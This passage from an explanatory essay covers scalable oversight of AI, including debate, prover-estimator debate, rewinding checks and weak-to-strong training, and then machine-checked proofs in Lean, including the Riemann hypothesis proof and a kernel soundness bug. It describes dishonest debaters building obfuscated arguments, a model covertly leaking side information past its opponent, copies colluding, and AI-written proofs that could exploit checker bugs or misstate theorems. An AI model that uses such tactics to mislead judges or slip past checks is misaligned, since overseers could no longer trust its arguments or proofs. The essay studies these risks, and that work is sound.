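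Debate can also settle questions with too many parts for the judge to examine. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 64. The judge can add and can test one number, but has no time to test all of them. The correct answer is 18, and Alice says 19. She then has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 19. She says 11 and 8. Bob knows there are only 7 in the upper half, so he challenges the 8. Alice has to split the upper half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge can test.

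| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

Alice chooses where to put the extra prime, but she can't get rid of it, because her figures must add up to the total she has already given. After six splits she has to defend the claim that 49 is prime. The judge sees that 49 is 7 times 7 and declares Bob the winner. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 splits. If Alice had said 18 and split it honestly, Bob would have had nothing false to challenge.

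### What Irving and colleagues proved

Irving and colleagues proved a general theorem about debates of this kind. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which is the fixed-power limit on steps that defines P. If one model proposes answers and the program checks them, the two can solve the problems in NP.

When a second model, Bob, can reply, Alice has to make a statement *x* such that the judge rules in her favor whatever reply *y* Bob gives. Each extra round of argument adds another level of difficulty to the problems that debate can settle. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number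 of moves.

According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the correct answer when both sides debate perfectly. In principle, a fast judge could settle questions that might take an astronomically long time to work out. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, and the judge in the theorem never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because real judges are people and real models have limits.

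Amplification can in theory reach the same class of problems as debate, but it may need more steps. It would take about ten levels of pairwise comparisons to find the best of 1,000 vacation destinations. In a debate, one debater names the best destination and the other fails to name a better one.

With human judges, debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues think this needs testing and give reasons why it might be false. Some judges might believe whatever they already wanted to believe, and others might not be able to follow the argument. For example, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long might come down to whether one line follows from three others that are full of terms the judge has never seen. A careful judge could check the logic without knowing the terms, but Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about relying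 on this.

Judges can reward a model for showing that a question can't be settled, so that it doesn't have to give a confident answer it can't support. They need to do this carefully, because a model that could always win by answering that the question can't be settled would be useless.

Debate also assumes that the two models are about equally strong and that each gains from exposing the other. Two copies of one model are equally strong, but they also have the same blind spots. If neither knows that a steel alloy turns brittle in the cold, neither can warn a county engineer about a bridge made of it. Debate is better suited to exposing lies than mistakes that both models make. Rewarding both models when they seem honest would be risky, because they could agree on a false story. Training might also go in circles, with the models becoming honest, forgetting how to catch lies, and then starting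 to benefit from lying again.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could win because he knew how many primes were in each part of the range. But a model might know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

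For example, fast tests can show that a large number has factors without finding them. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime, and Bob knows from such a test that she is wrong. Alice splits the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and claims that neither contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing where a factor lies, and finding that out is practically impossible for numbers this large. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up challenging a small range that contains no factors, and lose.

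Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano describe how to make such arguments. The debater picks a claim that would support the desired answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on, producing a large argument made of plausible claims, some of them false.

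The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many honest ones are long too. When Alice's argument is dishonest, Bob can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. Checking a few steps is unlikely to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost all the steps in the dishonest one are correct. If one of a million steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 0.01% chance of finding it.

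Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, judges may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate can no longer solve every problem in PSPACE. It can solve at most those in MA, a much more modest class that is like NP except that the checker can use random numbers and occasionally make a mistake.

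AI help with checking would matter most for knowledge that is hard to put into words. An engineer who has inspected hundreds of bridges might be 90% sure that one is unsafe, but unable to write down an argument that would justify a county board member in being equally sure. AI models may have far more knowledge of this kind than people do.

One response is to make the debating AI write out its whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that under such rules the model arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even if its computing time is limited. But a model that had written a large program would have to explain how and why every piece works, in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be far too long to produce even when the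 AI's own version is short.

### Letting the opponent be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, and a person decides the last round.

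After each split, Alice is scored on the gap between the probability Bob gave the whole claim and the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. She earns points if she correctly predicted which would be higher, and she earns more if the gap is large. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob bluffs early and has to tell the truth later, an honest Alice can win back more than she lost.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again, his estimate will probably be off by no more than 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't locate, whereas under the older rules Bob would probably have lost.

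The theorem shows that an honest prover who knows the answers to all her subclaims can win against any estimator if her argument is stable. It also shows that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computing power, even if the argument is not stable.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies support it. Ten of the 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong for that conclusion to fail, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps, ρ can be as high as 1,000, because a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion.

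A low ρ also makes training practical. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, the older form of debate might need on the order of 100,000 debates to catch a single flaw. If ρ is 4, prover-estimator debate needs roughly 4⁵, or about 1,000, to give a useful signal. But in the theorem's bound, each extra subclaim per round multiplies the computation Bob needs by more than eight, so Alice can't split a claim into hundreds of parts at once.

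Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their rules will reject some true claims. Under these rules, a correct argument that depends delicately on every step looks the same as an obfuscated one, so Alice loses. They consider rejecting true claims safer than accepting false ones, and suggest that models could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

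The theorem is also about average results, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof's method for constructing one requires the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. The theorem also treats the person's final judgments as the truth, so it offers no protection against people's systematic mistakes. The theorem itself was not easy to check. An earlier version contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the paper's six authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

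### Steering a judge who reaches the right verdict

Even a debate that ends with the correct verdict can influence the judge's views on other questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The model may have several sound arguments available, and could pick those that also suggest the owner neglected maintenance. Nobody cross-examines the model on maintenance because the judge wasn't asked to decide about it.

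They proved a version of this for a debate in which Alice reports a long series of probabilities and Bob can challenge any that is too far off. Alice shifts every report slightly, upward if the answer to a side question is yes and downward if it is no. If the shifts are small enough, an honest Bob will almost never have grounds to challenge them, and Alice's chance of winning hardly changes. But the transcript gradually reveals the answer to the side question. The information revealed grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift, so if Alice halves the shift, she needs about four times as many rounds to reveal the same amount.

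The theorem is narrower than the bridge example. It shows that a model can slip extra information past its opponent, but not that a judge will believe something false. The model is also honest only in the sense that each report is accurate enough to pass. Still, rules that check only the verdict and the individual reports would not detect the extra information.

Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports. Averaging 100 reports can reveal a consistent bias one-tenth the size of the smallest bias detectable in a single report. This gives the judge more work, and the defense is designed for this particular trick. It also depends on Bob trying to expose the bias, which he might not do if he were a copy of Alice with the same hidden aim.

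### Questioning a single model

Debate works only if at least one of the models argues for the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that doesn't require any model to be truthful. They use the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its exact state and restore it later.

Suppose a model judges whether each of 10,000 company documents meets a legal standard, then uses those judgments to decide whether most of them do. A checking program asks the model what it recorded for one document, restores the model to its earlier state, and asks about another. The model has no memory of the previous question, so it can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones. The program compares a random sample of the recorded judgments with a person's judgments of the same documents. It also spot-checks whether the model's conclusion follows from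 its records.

This works if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would hold even if a small fraction of the judgments changed. If the conclusion can survive changes to 5% of the judgments, the model must get more than 500 of the 10,000 wrong to support a false one. A random sample of 60 would then have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. The same sample size would work for ten million documents.

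Many important conclusions are not robust. For example, a single letter may prove that a company broke the law, and a random sample of 60 documents would almost certainly miss it. The guarantee also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. Only one model is involved, so it has no opponent to collude with. But Guan and colleagues treat the human judgments as correct by definition, so if a model and a person misread a document in the same way, the check would miss the error.

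*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes. The user questions a single language model about a claim. Only passed checks count as evidence, so even a convincing explanation adds nothing unless the user can test part of it. The user accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

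A check counts only if someone knows how likely it is to catch a false claim, whatever the model does. Some mathematical checks easily meet this standard. For example, if a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, a user can run a quick random test that catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the user correctly runs five independent tests, a wrong result has at most about a 3% chance of passing them all.

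Other checks are much weaker. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 50 of its requirements, but the schedule breaks one. Checking one requirement at random has a 2% chance of finding the problem. Bringing the risk of accepting the faulty schedule below 5% would take 149 such checks, so checking all 50 requirements in order would be quicker.

More checks also mean more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If each round has a 98% chance that the model answers adequately and the user does the check correctly, a true claim has about a 90% chance of surviving 5 rounds but only about a 67% chance of surviving 20. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting a review into small checks can still be better than doing one large check, if the small ones are sufficiently easier to do well.

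Their guarantee depends on the accuracy of the error rates the user supplies. People can work these out for a multiplication or a schedule, but nobody knows how often an engineer's questions would fail to expose a false claim about the soil in a fifty-year flood strategy.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Barnes and Christiano suggest that if people can't verify some of what a model knows through step-by-step argument, they may have to rely on what it has learned from data. Weak-to-strong training can be used to study when that might work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large model to stand in for an AI system more capable than people.

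*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure in three steps. Researchers first train the small model on correct answers, which makes it a competent but imperfect teacher. They then train the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done with a perfect teacher. They compare the results using a measure called performance gap recovered:

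performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model trained on its answers gets 72%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The performance gap recovered is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. It would be 0 if the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. A model with a good score can still make many mistakes. In this example, the large model trained on the small model's answers gets 28 out of 100 questions wrong.

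A student can do better than its teacher because it may have already learned a lot about the subject. A large model trained on thousands of engineering reports may have picked up what makes a bridge safe, and the teacher's answers may only need to show that the task is to judge safety. Burns and colleagues therefore examined how clearly the large model already represented each task. They also tried a training method that makes the student more confident in its own predictions, which helps when the student is right and the teacher is wrong.

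A teacher's consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, as with the people who rated the robot hand. If the teacher wrongly approves every bridge design that stands on soft clay, the student can easily learn that soft clay is safe. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), concludes that the teacher has to perform well on new examples and have realistic confidence in its answers. It also warns that a student trained for too long may start to fit the teacher's mistakes.

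The method may work worst in the cases where people need it most. In image-recognition tests, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher fell further behind the student. Researchers also need correct answers to calculate this share. For work that no person can judge, they would have to assume that the student had improved on its teachers, and a mistake the student shared with its teachers would look like a correct answer.

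## Accepting machine-checked results that nobody understands

Debate and the other methods in the previous section all rely at some point on a person's opinion. A certificate removes that need for part of the job, because it is evidence that a simple, trusted procedure can check mechanically. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,633. Some mathematicians argue that a good enough certificate lets people accept a result they don't understand. In November 2026 the mathematical community accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in this way.

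### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of prose and symbols, and leave out steps that experts can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes every step in a precise computer language, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

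The part of Lean that people have to trust is the kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. One rule is that "if P, then Q" and P establish Q. Suppose a proof contains the statements "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even" and "12 is divisible by 4." The kernel confirms that the second statement matches the condition in the first, symbol for symbol, and accepts "12 is even." This takes no understanding of even numbers. A long proof may contain many millions of steps, and the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails.

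Lean also includes a lot of other software, such as tools that search for proofs or fill in routine details. Bugs in those tools can waste time, but they shouldn't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever the tools produce. For the same reason, people who trust the kernel and have read the statement of the theorem don't have to trust the proof's author, who could be a famous professor, an amateur or an AI system.

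*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes what happened after Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a journal a sixty-page proof that no 3×3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum.) The reviewer thought the proof was probably wrong, didn't look for the mistake, and suggested formalizing it in Lean with the help of AI. One step wouldn't go through. Fukui had shown that certain formulas were not perfect squares, but needed to show that their values never were. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square. To continue in Lean, Fukui had to write down the missing claim separately, and then saw that the sixty pages contained no proof of it.

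Until recently, formalizing a major proof took years. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing one theorem about packing spheres took about 20 person-years. Then in September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. It ran to 13 million lines, but mathematicians already had a readable proof from the 1990s. People had also verified proofs they didn't fully understand. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how a team under Johan Commelin, using Lean as a guide, checked and simplified one such proof, a difficult one that Peter Scholze had written himself.

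### A proof in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call its trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they all lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½. If so, the number of primes below any given number stays as close as possible to what mathematicians expect.

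On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covered a generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, but that Alpöge is a serious number theorist, now at Anthropic.

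Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but published no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge said in the note that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Mathematicians certified Alpöge's proof the next day, though nobody could have read it in that time.

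### The four tests

Eight days earlier, in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions for judging such claims. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Does the code prove that statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

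The first question was the easiest to answer because Alpöge hadn't written the statement himself but had used the one in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean that human experts check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the work behind that statement a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. In ordinary language, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at some number *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

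The exception for 1 shows how a small detail can make such a statement false. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's definition happened to give it one that nobody had chosen. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and a colleague saw the danger in an early version of the statement. If the value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal version of the hypothesis would have been false. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway. Experts settled this before anyone had a proof that depended on it.

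All 175,187 files of the code had also compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, as Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of other people got the same result.

To answer the third question, volunteers made a short file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two separate programs found that this statement exactly matched the theorem Alpöge's code proved. Sutherland also listed the proof's axioms, the claims it assumes without proof. Someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis itself as an axiom, but the proof used only the three standard axioms found throughout Mathlib.

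Finally, Sutherland exported the proof as a single file of about 62 gigabytes and ran it through checkers that other people had written independently of Lean's kernel. One of them, nanoda, accepted it after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes. An older version of con-leche couldn't process the file because it didn't support one kind of definition. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate set of checks that also finished without errors on November 21.

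That day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. No journal was involved, although Sutherland is the editor-in-chief of one.

A critic named Nielsen then objected that the proof was empty because it carries along a condition meant to describe some geometry, which the code defines as always true. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the archive, using 52 hours of computer time, and confirmed that Nielsen was right about the condition. But an empty step doesn't undermine a valid conclusion. Someone who notes that 2 = 2 on the way to proving that 5 = 2 + 3 has still proved that 5 = 2 + 3. The proof passes the geometric condition from place to place, but Schiller traced the 1,478,219 definitions and results on which the theorem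 depends and found no step that extracts information from the condition.

Nielsen's question about what the steps meant was reasonable. Somebody will have to answer it to explain the proof, but the answer doesn't affect whether the theorem is true.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On October 6, six weeks before Alpöge's proof, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) count 372 open problems that OpenAI claimed to have solved fully or partially. Torres cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of the results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts.

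About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, so the kernel can't have confirmed it. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a different result that Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI had described the files only as Lean code that went with the papers.

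OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Three retractions out of roughly 400 papers without code are weak evidence of how many others are wrong, since nobody knows how many of the papers had been closely examined by people.

More than a month after the release, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions. He had no reason to expect bad answers. The Riemann hypothesis was famous enough that dozens of people set aside other work to test one proof, and it already had a trusted statement in Mathlib. Few of the 722 papers were likely to get the same attention.

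### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right and compiles, but is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, including 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Compiling a statement shows only that it is grammatical. No proof of this statement could compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would discover that something was wrong.

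A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author covers only the case *n* = 4, which Fermat himself proved in the 17th century. The kernel would accept a valid proof, and a careless reader might think it had confirmed the whole theorem. In formal mathematics written by AI agents, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) found similar mistakes that the kernel accepts, including restrictions on the numbers a theorem covers, extra assumptions that weaken it, and statements with parts missing.

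*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. People have to check that themselves. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the code, and the human team and an author of the original theorem reviewed the formal statement and every definition behind it, down to Lean's most basic terms.

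Checking the definitions in a formal proof can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. This makes some sense, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof could also succeed because a wrong definition made the theorem easier to prove.

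AI could help compare the formal statement with the original, but then people would have to rely on the AI's judgment again. For example, *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) counts a formal statement as faithful only if it compiles and two language models from different companies agree that it matches the original. A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether those models are right.

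The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton think the problem goes deeper, because mathematicians don't always know what they mean. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler proved that V − E + F = 2 for any solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are its numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to find a definition that did. With a proof assistant, Euler could have verified his formula for some definition of a solid, but he would still have had to work out which definition to use.

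This worry is more serious for new areas of mathematics than for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have worked with the zeta function since the 19th century, and Sutherland linked the theorem to separately formalized statements in ordinary arithmetic that don't mention zeros.

### A bug in the kernel

The certificate also can't be trusted if the kernel has a bug that lets false proofs through. People found such a bug in July 2026, in connection with the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

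On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that Lean's kernel accepted even though it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, so an invalid expression could get through. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same bug could have produced a "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, or of its opposite. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

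A second checker is supposed to protect against this, but the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug that someone had just fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the second checker to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only to find that it won't start when their own breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specializing in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

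A second checker helps, but it protects less against an author who searches for a proof that exploits a different bug in each checker. Lean's manual treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers that come with proofs of their own. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and proved, under close human supervision, that everything it accepts is consistent with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This rules out ordinary programming mistakes in con-leche. Users must still trust Lean's original kernel, which checked that proof, and the software that turns con-leche's code into a working program, which could have bugs. The developers also produced a version in a different programming language, because the same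 bug is unlikely to affect both. These two checkers and several others have accepted the Riemann proof.

DeMillo and Lipton find none of this reassuring, because people still have to trust the kernel, the software that built it and the operating system underneath, and each new checker is one more program that might be wrong. They also worry that a false result could enter a shared library, from which people could then prove anything. That's a real danger, but human proofs have the same problem. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong. Readers had trusted him and hadn't checked the hard parts.

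Breitner, who built con-leche with AI's help, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Others expect worse, and *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* describes a public bet that within a year, a false proof that passes the machine checks will also survive scrutiny by people and AI. The Collatz disproof did not survive scrutiny because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could see that it was cheating, but a similar trick would be much harder to notice in 17 million lines.

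### Whether a proof has to be understood

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, attacking it, simplifying it, teaching it and using its ideas elsewhere, and that a written proof alone doesn't establish the theorem. They thought programmers who hoped to prove their software correct would fail, because the proofs would be so long and tedious that nobody would want to read or discuss them.

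DeMillo and Lipton think the events of 2026 have proved them right. They think a formal proof that people can't read provides only one bit of information, that the theorem passed. A graduate student can't learn a technique from it to apply to another problem. They challenge AI companies to pick one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and answer the audience's questions. They also cite the mathematician Terence Tao's worry that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more insightful ones.

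DeMillo and Lipton wrote that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the Riemann proof passed every checker that could process it. A checker's one-bit answer can also be very useful. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, people can rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

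Their claim about acceptance has held up better. Lean's users had to agree on a statement, run the checks and announce the result, which is a social process even if reading the proof wasn't part of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians. Fukui thinks these rules are out of date for problems with an agreed formal statement. But the institute may reasonably want to know that mathematicians have learned something from the proof before it pays.

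De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have a special status because readers don't have to take anybody's word for them. In principle, a reader can go through a proof alone and see why the theorem is true, but this requires proofs that people can understand and share with each other. Mathematicians have long regarded formal proof as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate, and De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written proofs is a reason to reconsider that view.

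Mathematicians already take each other's word for a great deal. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and no referee ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced that it was complete in 1983, but one part stayed open until 2004, when two of them filled the gap with more than 1,200 pages. By comparison, anyone with a computer with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat Sutherland's checks instead of taking his word for the result. They would still have to trust the checker, and they wouldn't learn why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but the missing part is an explanation, and the checks still give a reason to believe the theorem.

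In a post on the history of formal proof, Thomas Hales writes that he values mathematics above all for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization." He has personal reasons to care about reliability. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof took up about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees were reportedly only 99% certain that it was correct and couldn't check all the computations. Hales then led a team that finished a formal proof in 2014.

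Human review can also end in deadlock. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication interact. Two experts reported a serious gap in 2018, and Mochizuki rejected their criticism. His own institute's journal published the proof in 2021, after a committee that excluded him approved it. Most mathematicians still don't accept it. Nobody has formalized the argument, so the dispute can't yet be settled by checking the proof with a kernel.

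Hales and his opponents want different things from a proof. A certificate provides good evidence that a theorem is true, which is mainly what an engineer relying on it needs, but it doesn't supply the ideas a mathematician needs to solve the next problem. It's possible to have both a certificate and an understanding of the proof. When Claude found an earlier result about the zeta function, Anthropic had Alpöge and a colleague study the work to understand it while Claude and another employee produced a version in Lean.

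### Whether explanations will follow

People who accept the Riemann proof generally hope that an explanation will come later. There has already been some progress. On November 25, five days after the release, a rewritten version appeared with 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. Someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need almost 48 years for the first version and less than four months for the second. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. By November 22 it had reached 265 pages but still relied on thirteen claims it didn't prove. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

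The shortened proof is easier to study because mathematicians know it is correct. They don't have to worry that a confusing passage might be wrong, or that they will find a fatal gap after years of study. They can ask which steps matter and whether those steps would help with other problems. Three mathematicians have proposed an open online collaboration to write a readable proof.

A chess experiment gives some reason for optimism. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings for ideas that human players didn't seem to use. They kept only those they could teach to a weaker version of the program through examples. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves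 in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices without any explanation in words, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

The experiment shows that experts can learn something from a system that is much stronger than they are and can't explain itself. But four players are too few to measure how well this works, and the researchers had thrown out the ideas that were hardest to teach, which may include some of what makes AlphaZero strong. A chess position is also small enough to take in at a glance, which makes it much easier to learn from than a proof of 100,000 lines.

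Ted Chiang imagined what might happen if explanations never caught up. His short story "Catching crumbs from the table," which *Nature* published in 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal. Enhanced "metahumans" have moved so far ahead that ordinary people haven't submitted any original research to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists instead interpret the metahumans' publications and take apart their inventions to see how they work. Some people in the story think this is a waste of time, but the editorial defends it, partly because human researchers might notice uses that the metahumans have overlooked. Humans in the story still benefit from the discoveries, though they understand only some of them.

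### Work without a full specification

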